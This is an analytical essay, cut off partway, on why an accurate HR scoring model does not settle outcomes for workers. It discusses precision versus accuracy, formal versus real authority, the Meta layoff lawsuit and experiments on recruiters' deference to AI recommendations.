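# How managerial override and employee feedback change the effects of an accurate HR model

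## What an accurate HR model does and does not settle

An HR model is a statistical or AI system that scores, ranks or flags job applicants or employees to inform decisions such as whom to interview, promote, discipline or dismiss. Employers use these models to estimate how long an applicant would stay, how well someone will perform, who is about to resign and who may have broken a rule. Checking how often a model's predictions come true measures its accuracy, but not its effects on the people it scores. Two firms can use the same model with the same error rates, and one may dismiss innocent employees while the other finds most of the errors before anyone loses a job.

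Harm from an accurate HR model is more puzzling than harm from an inaccurate or biased one, because the usual remedy, a better model, is already in place. A model is accurate here if its predictions of the outcome it was built to predict are right about as often as its makers claim, and if its error rates are similar across groups such as men and women. Its effects on a workforce depend on how managers use its output and whether employees can respond to it.

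### How common the tools are

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about algorithmic management, which is software that fully or partly automates tasks human managers used to do. The survey, reported in Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu's working paper *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), produced the first representative figures across countries. According to the OECD's brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90% of US managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

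These headline numbers include far more than HR models. The survey covered 15 uses, including allocating shifts and tracking working time, and its definition counts tools that only collect data about workers. Many of the tools involve no AI. The OECD itself notes that this broad definition raises the figures.

Tools that evaluate workers are more relevant here, and 90% of US firms have them, compared with 35% of firms in the European countries and 11% in Japan. Tools for sanctioning poor performance are more relevant still. Across the six countries, 14% of firms have them, while 23% have tools for rewarding good performance. The survey's 15 uses do not include hiring, so it provides no count of models that screen applicants.

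Other surveys use different definitions and get different numbers. In *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, Desmarais (2025) gives that share for decisions that affect employees' working lives. In October 2026 the European Commission published a Eurobarometer poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports that 42% of them already used AI or algorithmic management, mostly in a limited and experimental way. Of those users, 36% monitored performance and productivity with it. It seems safe to conclude that software that evaluates workers is routine in the United States and a minority practice in Europe and Japan. It is much less clear how many firms let it influence dismissals.

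### Prediction, rule and decision

People often say "the algorithm" when they mean a prediction, a recommendation and a decision together. A prediction is an estimate about a person, such as a 70% chance that an employee will resign within a year. A rule turns that estimate into a recommendation, which is whatever the manager sees on the screen, such as a score, colour, rank, flag or proposed action. The decision is what the firm then does.

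Resignation models show that the same accurate prediction can lead to different decisions. *Mitigating Attrition* (2025), a technical paper, describes a method that estimates each employee's probability of leaving, then combines the probabilities by team, location or job family into risk scores for business leaders. *Employee Turnover Prediction* (2025) presents a deep-learning model for the same task and describes several uses for it. An HR department could use the predictions to persuade people to stay or to prepare for their departure. Recruiters elsewhere could use them to find candidates who are ready to move. An employer could also drop likely leavers from the promotion list without telling them. A 70% probability of leaving could therefore lead to a raise for one employee and a missed promotion for another, even though the prediction is equally accurate for both.

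How much an accurate model settles also depends on what it predicts. A firm can check predictions of tenure and resignation against its payroll. Performance is harder to check because the record is often a manager's rating. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns in its AI guidance, *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), that when nobody can establish the truth independently, a system can look highly accurate while reproducing the average opinion of the people who labelled its data. A model may therefore predict next year's appraisal scores very well but settle little about who does good work. Whether someone committed misconduct is a matter of fact, but the firm usually learns it only about the people it investigates.

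An accurate model does not settle which rule a firm should use to act on its scores. Suppose two employees have scores of 0.55 and 0.65. With a cut-off of 0.6, only one appears on the manager's screen, in red. Someone had to choose that cut-off and decide whether red means "talk to this person" or "begin dismissal".

ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) describes a current lawsuit that shows what can be at stake in the decision. Current and former Meta staff allege that the company used activity monitoring and algorithmically assisted performance ranking to choose people for a round of layoffs, to the disadvantage of those on leave. Even if the allegations are true, the quality of the ranking is a separate question from how much weight anyone gave it in drawing up the list.

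Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports that 90% of companies in the Eurobarometer poll said people make the decisions, while 2% reported fully automated systems. But that answer covers two different practices. In advisory use, a person weighs the recommendation with other evidence and fairly often decides against it. In effectively final use, a person formally decides, but the outcome almost always follows the recommendation. A manager who approved every flag without reading it could still truthfully report that people make the decisions in her firm.

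### What the accuracy figure hides

Accuracy, in the statistical sense, is the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly. It does not distinguish between two kinds of error. A case is positive if the person has the property the model is meant to detect. A false positive is a case that the model wrongly labels as positive, and a false negative is a positive case that it misses. Precision and recall reflect these errors separately. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of positive cases that the model finds.

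The harm each type of error does, and who bears it, depends on how the model is used. The ICO gives the example of a filter that picks qualified candidates from their CVs. A false positive sends an unqualified candidate to an interview, which wastes some time on both sides, while a false negative denies a qualified candidate the chance of a job. In a model used to detect misconduct, the false positive is the more harmful error because it flags an employee who did nothing wrong.

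In a hypothetical firm of 2,000 employees, 100 falsified their time records. An HR model flags 90% of those 100 and 5% of the 1,900 who kept honest records.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified time records | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Kept honest records | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

The model correctly flags 90 falsifiers and correctly leaves 1,805 honest employees unflagged, so it is right about 1,895 of 2,000 employees, an accuracy of 94.75%. Its precision is only 48.6%, because 90 of the 185 employees it flags are falsifiers and the other 95 did nothing wrong. A manager who hears "95% accurate" may well suppose that a flagged employee is about 95% likely to have cheated, but the precision is the figure that gives that likelihood.

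Nothing has gone wrong with the model here. It errs on one honest employee in twenty, exactly as its makers claim. There are simply nineteen honest employees for every falsifier, and a small fraction of a large group can outnumber a large fraction of a small one. If *p* is the share of employees who falsified records, *r* the share of falsifiers whom the model flags and *f* the share of honest employees whom it flags, then

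precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *r* = 0.9 and *f* = *p* = 0.05 this comes to 0.045 / 0.0925, again 48.6%. Precision would change with the workforce even if the model's two rates stayed the same. If 400 of the 2,000 employees had falsified records, the model would produce 360 correct flags and 80 wrong ones, a precision of 82%. If only 20 had done so, it would produce 18 correct flags and 99 wrong ones, a precision of 15%. Yet accuracy would be almost the same, at 94% in the first case and 94.95% in the second. A manager therefore cannot work out how likely a flagged employee is to be guilty from a vendor's accuracy figure alone, even if that figure is true.

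The accuracy figure is also a poor measure of usefulness. Flagging nobody in the original firm would be correct for 1,900 of 2,000 people, or 95%, which is slightly better than the model. The ICO similarly points out that if 90% of the messages in an inbox are spam, a filter that labels every message as spam is 90% accurate but worthless. *Mitigating Attrition* therefore advises developers to use measures such as precision and recall when the outcome is rare.

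The flags are still very useful to an investigator who has to choose where to look first. Before the model runs, an employee picked at random has a 5% chance of being a falsifier. A flag raises that chance nearly tenfold, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about half a percent, since only 10 of the 1,815 unflagged employees were falsifiers.

### What follows if the firm acts on every flag

Suppose the firm dismisses everyone the model flags. It dismisses 185 people, 95 of them wrongly, and keeps 10 falsifiers.

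Whether dismissing every flagged employee is a bad policy depends on how the firm weighs wrongful dismissals against falsifiers left in post. Compared with dismissing nobody, the policy removes 90 falsifiers and wrongly dismisses 95 honest employees. It is therefore better only if dismissing one honest employee is less than 90/95 as bad as leaving one falsifier in post, which few people would accept on reflection. If the same model's flags led instead to a short, fair conversation about the time sheets, a wrong flag would put an honest employee through an uncomfortable half hour, and looking into all 185 cases seems reasonable.

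The firm could reduce wrong flags by improving the model or raising the cut-off for a flag. The improvement would have to be large. To reach a precision of 90% while still catching 90 falsifiers, the model could wrongly flag only 10 of the 1,900 honest employees, about half a percent instead of 5%, and those 10 would still lose their jobs. If a higher cut-off caught 60 falsifiers and flagged 19 honest employees, precision would rise to 76%, but 40 falsifiers would go undetected. That may well be a better trade-off, but the firm has to decide whether to make it, and the quality of the predictions does not settle that decision.

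The ICO also wants organisations to label outputs of this kind in their records as statistically informed guesses about a person, so that nobody later mistakes them for facts. If the model's output is "48.6% likely to have falsified time records", writing only "falsified time records" in the personnel file presents a guess as a finding.

### Authority, competence and feedback

The usual remedy is to have a person decide whether a flag leads to dismissal. ITPro reports that California's No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Whether the person helps the 95 depends on three conditions, and a firm can meet one without the others.

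An accurate model does not settle whether managers have the authority to override it, meaning the right to decide against its recommendation and the time and protection to use that right. A supervisor with one afternoon to review 185 files has the right but not the time. A supervisor who must answer personally for every employee she clears who later turns out to have cheated has the right but not the protection. The OECD survey gives some reason to worry about this. Among managers who use the tools, the most common complaint, from 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. But managers also said the tools gave them more autonomy in their decisions. Both findings are self-reported and cover shift planners as well as evaluation tools, so they are at most suggestive about dismissals.

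A manager also needs competence to override, which is the ability to tell when the model is wrong from when it is right. Without it, she may clear the guilty as readily as the innocent, and her overrides can leave the firm worse off than the model alone would. Competence often depends on private information, meaning relevant facts that the manager knows and the model lacks. For example, she may know that one of the flagged employees was working at a client's site that week, where the firm's time clock could not register him. Understanding the model's reasoning might also help, but 27% of the managers the OECD surveyed reported difficulty doing so.

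The remaining condition is employee feedback, meaning any channel through which the person scored can supply facts, object or appeal. Many firms report having such channels. Nearly 90% of managers in the OECD survey said that their firm had at least one measure to govern its tools, such as complaint channels, audits or worker consultation, and almost two-thirds of firms reported consultation. But in its response, *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) points out that these consultations mainly reached managers. The OECD says that researchers still need to assess how well any of the measures work.

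Consulting staff before introducing a tool is different from hearing from an employee it flags. The employee may be able to show that he corrected his time sheet the next morning and that the correction never reached the system. His manager may not know this, and the firm will find out only if it tells the employee about the flag and lets him reply before it dismisses him.

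## How a recommendation becomes the decision

If the firm dismisses that employee without asking him, its records will show that his supervisor made the decision. In one sense she did, since only she could sign the letter. But the flag was her only information, and she would have decided differently if it had been different. Economists call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over the outcome real authority. Aghion and Tirole built a theory of organisations on this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997).

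Their theory explains why a boss who is free to reject a subordinate's proposals may still accept nearly all of them. She has several projects to choose from, some of them ruinous, and does not know which. Picking one blindly would be worse than doing nothing. If the subordinate has studied the projects and wants roughly what she wants, his proposal is better than doing nothing, so she accepts it. She keeps the formal authority, but he has the real authority because he is better informed.

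Similarly, a supervisor reviewing flags has formal authority over every case, but she has real authority only when she knows something beyond the flag, for example, that the employee was at a client's site. When she knows only the flag, real authority belongs to whoever built the model and chose the cut-off.

### When a firm should leave the decision to a person

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this theory to a firm that can give the final decision to a human or an AI. One example is a hiring manager working with software that filters applicants. The manager may notice things about an applicant that are not on the CV, but she may also want to discriminate. The AI decides according to the firm's aims but does not always produce an answer.

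In the basic version of the model, the AI finds the firm's best option with probability *E* and otherwise finds nothing. The manager can also investigate, and more effort makes her more likely to learn what the options are worth. If she then makes the choice, she picks her own favourite, which gives the firm a fraction α of what it would get from its best option. The firm's best option gives her a fraction β of what she would get from her favourite. The closer α and β are to 1, the more closely the manager's preferences match the firm's.

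The firm first decides who has authority, and the manager then decides how hard to work. If the AI has authority, her findings matter only when the AI has found nothing. If she has authority, they also matter when the AI has an answer, because she can choose her own favourite instead. She therefore works at least as hard when the decision is hers. Let *h* be the probability that she learns the facts when she has authority, and *a* the probability when the AI has it. Counting the firm's best option as worth 1, the firm can expect

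*h*α + (1 − *h*)*E* if the manager decides, and

*E* + (1 − *E*)*a*α if the AI decides.

The main result follows from comparing the two. If *E* is at least as large as α, the firm should always give the AI authority, because the manager's aims are too far from the firm's. Otherwise it should do so only if

(1 − *E*) / (1 − *E*/α) ≥ *h*/*a*.

The right-hand side is how many times more likely the manager is to learn the facts when she has the authority to decide than when she doesn't. The larger this ratio, the stronger the case for leaving the decision to her.

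Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.5 and the AI finds an answer half the time. With a simple quadratic cost of effort, and a benefit to the manager of 0.8 from her favourite option, the model gives these results:

| Arrangement | Chance that the manager learns the facts | Expected value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Manager decides | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| AI decides | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| AI decides, but she works as hard as before | 0.60 | 0.77 |

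As the last row shows, the firm would do better to let the AI decide if the manager worked equally hard under both arrangements. Giving her the final decision is better here only because she investigates less when her findings are less likely to affect the outcome.

The same effect can leave a firm worse off with a better AI. In this example, the firm would get 0.72 with no AI. An AI that found an answer a fifth of the time would reduce that to 0.70, even with the manager in charge, because she would work less hard and the AI would not fully make up for it. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have, or even one whose recommendations its managers dislike, because the managers will then keep investigating.

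Real authority can also shift to the AI while the manager keeps formal authority. If the AI in the example found an answer 80% of the time, the firm would still do best to leave the decision to the manager. But she would learn the facts herself in only 48% of cases, so she would accept 52% of the AI's recommendations without knowing the facts.

The paper is theoretical and has no data on how hard managers work, so it can't show whether people stop checking a model that is usually right. The basic version of the theory also makes following the AI safer than it is in most HR departments, because its AI either correctly identifies the firm's best option or makes no recommendation. The time-record model, by contrast, produced 95 wrong flags that looked the same as its 90 correct ones. A manager who follows such a model whenever she knows nothing herself will sometimes follow a wrong flag.

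### How advice hardens

A firm may settle whether the human or the model should have authority through the design of a screen or the size of a workload, without ever discussing the question. Several ordinary choices like these turn the model's advice into something close to a decision.

A recommendation becomes the decision most completely when an HR model produces a shortlist. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications and its model gives a recruiter the 50 highest-scoring ones as people to interview. The recruiter reads all 50 and invites 20. She has gone against the model in 30 of the 50 cases, so she can honestly describe it as a tool that advises her. But the software rejects the other 950 applicants without anyone reading their applications, so the model's recommendation is final for them.

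When a model scores 1,000 applicants for a job and a recruiter reviews only the 50 it shortlists, the other 950 are rejected without anyone reading their applications. A rejected applicant cannot tell whether a recruiter considered her and preferred someone else or nobody opened her file. Even a good recruiter can correct the model's mistakes only in the applications she sees. Some shortlist is probably unavoidable with this many applications, but an employer that calls the whole process human-led is accurate about only 5% of the applicants.

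A large caseload can have nearly the same effect even if a person reviews every file. If the afternoon lasts four hours, the supervisor with one afternoon for 185 flagged employees has about 78 seconds for each. That is enough time to read the flag and glance at a time sheet, but not to call a client and ask who was on site that week, which may be the only way to find out that the flag is wrong.

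She might instead review some of the files properly. At four minutes each, she would finish 60 and leave 125 unread. What happens to the unread cases depends on the default, which is what the system does if nobody acts. If it starts a dismissal unless she objects by the end of the day, the firm dismisses all 125 employees, about 64 of whom are honest if the unread files are a typical mixture. If it does nothing until she confirms a flag, those 64 keep their jobs, and so do about 61 falsifiers. Both versions have the same predictions and the same supervisor, with the same right to overrule the model.

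Firms often have good reason to then make managers explain their overrides. An explanation discourages careless or biased overrides and leaves a record for others to check. But if only overrides need an explanation, agreeing with the model becomes easier than disagreeing. Suppose the supervisor can confirm a flag with one click but must spend ten minutes writing a justification to clear someone. Clearing all 95 honest employees would take her almost 16 hours. In her four-hour afternoon she could clear 24 at most, even if she knew from the start which flags were wrong. Agreeing is also safer for her, since she can cite the model if the decision turns out badly. Requiring a reason for both answers would take more time overall, but agreeing would no longer be quicker.

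Some evidence suggests that friction of this kind does not always stop people from overriding a wrong recommendation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child welfare hotline, where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They evidently had other information about the family and thought it was worth asking for approval. A supervisor with 78 seconds and a time sheet may lack both that kind of information and the inclination to override the recommendation.

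An adherence target makes the model's advice even more binding by limiting how often managers may disagree. Suppose the firm hears that its model is 95% accurate and concludes that supervisors should follow it at least 95% of the time. They could then override only nine of 185 flags. Even a supervisor who could identify every wrong flag would have to confirm 86 of them to meet her target. The firm has confused the model's accuracy with its precision, which is only 48.6%.

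### Why the override rate is not enough

The obvious way to check whether a model's output is advice or in practice the decision is to count how often people decide against it. This override rate is easy to calculate if the firm stores both the recommendation and the final decision, but it depends heavily on which cases the firm counts. In the hiring example, the rate is 60% among the shortlisted applicants and 3% among all 1,000. You can't tell from either figure that the rate was zero among the other 950, because nobody read their applications and so nobody could override the model.

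A low override rate doesn't show whether reviewers were careful, even when they see every case, because careful reviewers would rarely need to override an excellent model. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of its recommendations. Experts who find and reverse exactly those have an override rate of 2%, but so do reviewers who read nothing and reverse one recommendation in fifty at random.

The override rate becomes more informative once the firm knows how often the recommendations are wrong. If a share *w* of the flags is wrong and managers override a share *v* of all flags, then at least *w* − *v* of the flags are uncorrected errors. In the time-record example, 51% of the flags are wrong. If the supervisor overrode only two of the 185, at least 93 honest employees would remain on the dismissal list, and more would remain if either override cleared a falsifier. A high override rate doesn't prove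 good review either, because managers may be overriding correct flags.

Poland's system for profiling unemployed people is the best-known case of a very low override rate. From 2014, job centre clerks interviewed people who registered as unemployed and entered their answers into a computer, which assigned each person to one of three profiles. The profile determined what help a person could receive, and people in the third profile could get very little. Clerks were allowed to change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58% of cases.

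That number alone could mean the system was right 994 times in a thousand, but this is hard to believe of a short interview scored by computer. Researchers who studied the job centres offered more likely explanations, including the clerks' lack of time, their fear of trouble with superiors and their belief that the computer was more objective. The clerks seem to have decided very few profiles themselves, although they had formal authority over all of them.

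Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished profiling in 2019. The tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, rather than an act of parliament, set out which personal data the job centres could collect for the profile. It did not base its ruling on the clerks' passivity.

Time per case helps to interpret a low override rate. If a clerk confirms a profile in 20 seconds, she cannot have checked anything outside the screen, even if the procedure manual requires it. Longer times are weaker evidence, because a manager may leave a file open during lunch. Expertise also matters, since an expert may settle an easy case in less time than a novice needs to read it. Time per case therefore limits how much a person could have checked, but it doesn't show whether the checking affected the outcome.

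### Would a different score have changed the decision?

A more direct test is whether the same person would have received a different decision if the manager had seen a different score. In the strictest form of effectively final use, the decision would change for everyone whose two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, whereas a manager who relies entirely on other evidence would decide the same way regardless of the score. This test works even for an excellent model because it measures the score's influence instead of inferring it from agreement between the manager and the model.

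Researchers cannot observe the same decision under two different scores, but they can show different scores at random to comparable groups. Giving some applicants deliberately bad scores would be unethical. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in a study at a highly selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models of about the same accuracy that often disagreed about individual applicants, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

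Both models estimated an applicant's probability of admission from the university's past decisions. One learned from a single earlier admissions cycle and the other from two. The officers saw the estimate as a score from 1 to 10 alongside the application, and did not know which model had produced it. The experiment covered 19,545 applications. The two models gave different scores to 14,305 of these (73.2%), and chance determined whether the officers saw the higher or the lower score.

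Lee and colleagues measured what they call algorithmic sensitivity, which is the probability of admission when officers see the higher score minus the probability when they see the lower one, averaged over the applicants on whom the models disagree. If admission followed the score, the difference would be large. They estimated it at 0.42 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (standard error = 0.33, *p* = 0.21). The effect also did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened. A few gap sizes produced significant results, but in opposite directions.

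Applicants with higher displayed scores were still much more likely to get in, but the experiment suggests this was mostly because strong applications tend to earn both high scores and offers. Someone who saw only the scores and the outcomes might have concluded that the officers were following the model. An HR department could make the same mistake about a manager whose decisions usually match the recommendations.

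The data rule out only average effects larger than about one percentage point. About 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point effect would have raised a typical applicant's chances by about a quarter, and the experiment cannot exclude effects slightly smaller than that. It also cannot show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them but discounted modest differences. The experiment compared two scores and had no group of applicants without one.

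The university had also avoided most of the arrangements that turn advice into a decision. No score advanced or eliminated an applicant automatically. The officers were experienced, they had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to where to direct their attention. Lee and colleagues did not vary any of these conditions, so they cannot say which mattered. Their experiment shows that a score can remain advisory at scale, but it gives little reason to expect the same when a supervisor must review 185 flags in an afternoon and meet an adherence target.

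Other field evidence is consistent with the setting mattering a great deal. According to Lee and colleagues, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores, but were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores and used the scores less over time. In a randomised trial of a different pretrial score, Imai and colleagues found that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions. This evidence comes from courts and a university, and managers in a company planning dismissals have different incentives.

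An employer could copy the admissions design fairly easily if it had two equally defensible models and managers who had not yet made up their minds. A result near zero would show that the recommendations were not determining the decisions. The managers might still be deciding badly, though, by ignoring a model that is better than they are.

### The Meta lawsuit

Workers who are not involved in the decision have none of these measurements. The lawsuit over Meta's 2026 layoffs illustrates the difficulty, though its central claims remain allegations. CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs* reports that 26 employees sued in July over cuts affecting about 8,000 people, roughly 10% of the workforce. They allege that Meta used activity monitoring, performance rankings, internal AI systems and data on how much staff used AI tools in the layoffs. They also say that people on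 leave could not build up many of these scores and that the company made no allowance for that.

According to the complaint against Meta, quoted in Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), the layoff list did not come from "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". Meta says the claims lack merit and said in its statement, "Workforce management and organizational decisions were and are made by people, not AI."

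These statements could both be true, though they seem to contradict each other. If a manager approved every name, Meta's answer would be correct as a statement about formal authority. The plaintiffs' complaint is about real authority, and it could still be right if the manager knew nothing beyond the rankings. To settle the matter, someone would need to know how often managers removed a name the rankings suggested, how long they spent on each person, and whether an employee with a different score would have stayed off the list.

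Meta may have records that bear on these questions, but the plaintiffs do not. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) reports that the judge, William Orrick, identified this as a basic obstacle, since "they were not in the rooms where it happened". In July he declined to halt the dismissals. The law firm Manatt's account of the order, *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, says he saw "serious questions" about the merits but thought arbitration, a private alternative to court, could remedy most of the harm. But he ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected four plaintiffs whose work visas it sponsored.

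Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that as of late August the evidence had not persuaded Orrick that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed in court. Orrick suggested that they use arbitration to pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. An audit could show how much the rankings influenced the list, but arbitration is confidential, as Reuters points out, so the other employees Meta laid off might never learn what it found.

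## Why reviewers stop checking a model that is usually right

Managers may follow a model's recommendations even when they are under no pressure to. A manager could have a week to review a layoff list, full authority to remove names and no adherence target, and still approve the list unchanged. Following a recommendation without checking it is deference, which psychologists also call automation bias.

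One reason reviewers stop checking, according to Athey and colleagues' theory, is that a manager works less hard when her findings are less likely to matter. Later work adds an AI that can be wrong and an experiment with real recruiters, but the evidence is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests.

### When a check is worth the effort

Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, begins with a recruiter who must accept or reject a candidate who is either good or bad. She gets a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. An AI gives her a score *s* between 0 and 1, and she can either go by the score or check the case herself, which reduces her payoff by *C*. In the basic version of the model, checking always reveals whether the candidate is good.

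If she checks, her payoff is 1 − *C*. If she relies on the score, her expected payoff is the probability that the more likely answer is right. She therefore checks only when the probability that the candidate is good is between *C* and 1 − *C*. With *C* = 0.2, she checks every case between 20% and 80% and leaves the rest to the AI.

How many cases fall in that range depends on the AI's precision, which Dell'Acqua represents with a parameter *a* (a different quantity from the precision of a set of flags). Scores follow the density *as*^(*a*−1) for good candidates and *a*(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1) for bad ones. When *a* is 1, both types get every score equally often, so the score is worthless. As *a* rises, good candidates' scores gather near 1 and bad candidates' near 0. If a share *p* of candidates is good, Bayes' rule gives

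P(good | *s*) = *ps*^(*a*−1) / [*ps*^(*a*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)^(*a*−1)].

Suppose half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.2. With *a* = 1.5, the recruiter stops checking only when the score is below 0.06 or above 0.94. With *a* = 2.5, she stops when it is below 0.28 or above 0.72. She makes a mistake only when a good candidate scores below the lower limit or a bad one scores above the upper limit.

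| | *a* = 1.5 | *a* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone is correct | 64.6% | 82.3% |
| Recruiter checks | 89.9% of cases | 39.1% of cases |
| Recruiter and AI together are correct | 98.6% | 95.7% |
| The same, if a check is right only 90% of the time | 86.7% | 89.6% |

In the third row, a much better AI leads to worse decisions. The better AI is wrong in only 7% of the cases that the recruiter leaves unchecked, compared with 14% for the weaker one. But she leaves six times as many cases unchecked with the better AI, so the number of mistakes triples.

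The recruiter is being reasonable when she checks less, because her payoff after subtracting the effort of checking is 0.88 per case with the better AI, up from 0.81. The candidates who get the extra wrong decisions don't benefit from the effort she saves.

The result depends heavily on perfect checking, as the last row shows. If a check is right only 90% of the time, it is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 to the recruiter, so she goes by the score whenever the AI leaves her more than 70% sure. The better AI then leads to better decisions. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that perfect checking is unrealistic but argues that the basic tension would survive without it. In this example, it survives in a weak form. A recruiter with a worthless AI would check everyone and be right 90% of the time, so both AIs still reduce accuracy slightly. But improving the AI makes decisions worse only while the AI alone is right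 less than about 70% of the time.

Under this rule, misunderstanding an accuracy figure can lead a supervisor to skip checks that are worth making. In the time-record example, a supervisor whose checks are reliable and cost 0.2 would look into every flag if she knew that a flag is right 48.6% of the time. If she mistook the model's 95% accuracy for that figure, she would look into none.

### The experiment with recruiters

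To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, each with at least a year's experience in HR, through an online freelance platform. He gave each of them 44 applications for a software engineering job and asked them to choose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an OECD survey of adult skills that includes a maths test, so he knew the right answer for every candidate.

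Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, a perfect one or none, and told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. Recruiters first practiced on 12 applications, eight of them with the AI, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The results come from the next 32 applications, for which recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check leaves 5,184 decisions.

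The figures for the three AI groups below add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| | No AI | AI about 75% accurate | AI about 85% accurate | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

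Recruiters followed a better AI more often, as the theory predicts. The experiment is known for finding that recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. But the gap in the share of correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap is clearer on the ten-point measure, which also counts the recruiter's confidence and gives the highest score to a correct decision made with extreme confidence. It is still borderline on that measure (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). The experiment therefore offers some evidence that the weaker AI helped recruiters be confident in the right decisions, but very little that it helped them choose better candidates.

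The evidence on time is stronger. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the other recruiters did. Those with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, and all the groups clicked to open parts of an application about equally often. The weaker AI seems to have slowed recruiters down, but it is much less clear that the better one made them less attentive than they would have been on their own.

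Most of the benefit from the weaker AI came from recruiters who said they had considerable HR experience. These recruiters also gained less than the others from the perfect AI, apparently because they were more willing to go against it. The groups are small, so the pattern is only suggestive.

### Would following the AI have been better?

The experiment compares recruiters with each other, while Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, compares them with the AI. Recruiters with the better AI made correct decisions 74.4% of the time, but they would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Recruiters with the weaker AI did about as well as that AI would have done alone.

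This objection is correct, and the results with the perfect AI strengthen it. Dell'Acqua told recruiters in that group that the AI's recommendations were right in more than 99% of cases, but they still went against it about 15% of the time and were no more accurate than the 85% AI would have been on its own. Their distrust made decisions less accurate, whereas in the basic theory it can only improve them, because it leads to extra checks and every check finds the truth.

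The published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often overrides helped. In every 100 cases, recruiters with the better AI overrode it about 26 times and made about 10.6 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone. If *c* overrides corrected an error and *w* created one, then *c* + *w* = 26 and *w* − *c* = 10.6, so about 8 overrides corrected an error and 18 created one.

The averages are probably too rough to support this split. The same calculation for the weaker AI implies that recruiters found 24 of its 25 errors, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time unaided. But the overall loss with the better AI does not depend on the split, because it is the difference between 74.4% and 85%.

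So the recruiters in the best-known experiment on excessive deference deferred too little to the AI. Dell'Acqua may still be right that people pay more attention when the AI is weaker, but a firm that chose the weaker AI for that reason would have made worse decisions than a firm that used the better AI without recruiters. Collins concludes that firms should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

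That conclusion suits this task, where a recruiter could know nothing about a candidate beyond the application and both kinds of error counted equally. Neither is true of dismissals, so an employer considering the same step there would need to know how much a supervisor can learn beyond what is in the file and how bad each kind of error is.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions said the better AI performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one "well" with "some" mistakes, so nobody can tell whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figures or the wording. He thinks the finding about time is more likely to replicate.

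The study is still influential, and the HBS AI Institute at Harvard presents it as foundational research. Its weak results for people working with AI are not unusual. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) reports that the researcher Alex Moehring had similarly disappointing results when he gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists.

### Following a faulty model

Accepting a bad model is a different mistake from ignoring a good one, so testing for it requires experiments with deliberately faulty recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied 528 people in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. They were members of the public, many with only a little hiring experience, unlike the HR professionals in a European Commission experiment.

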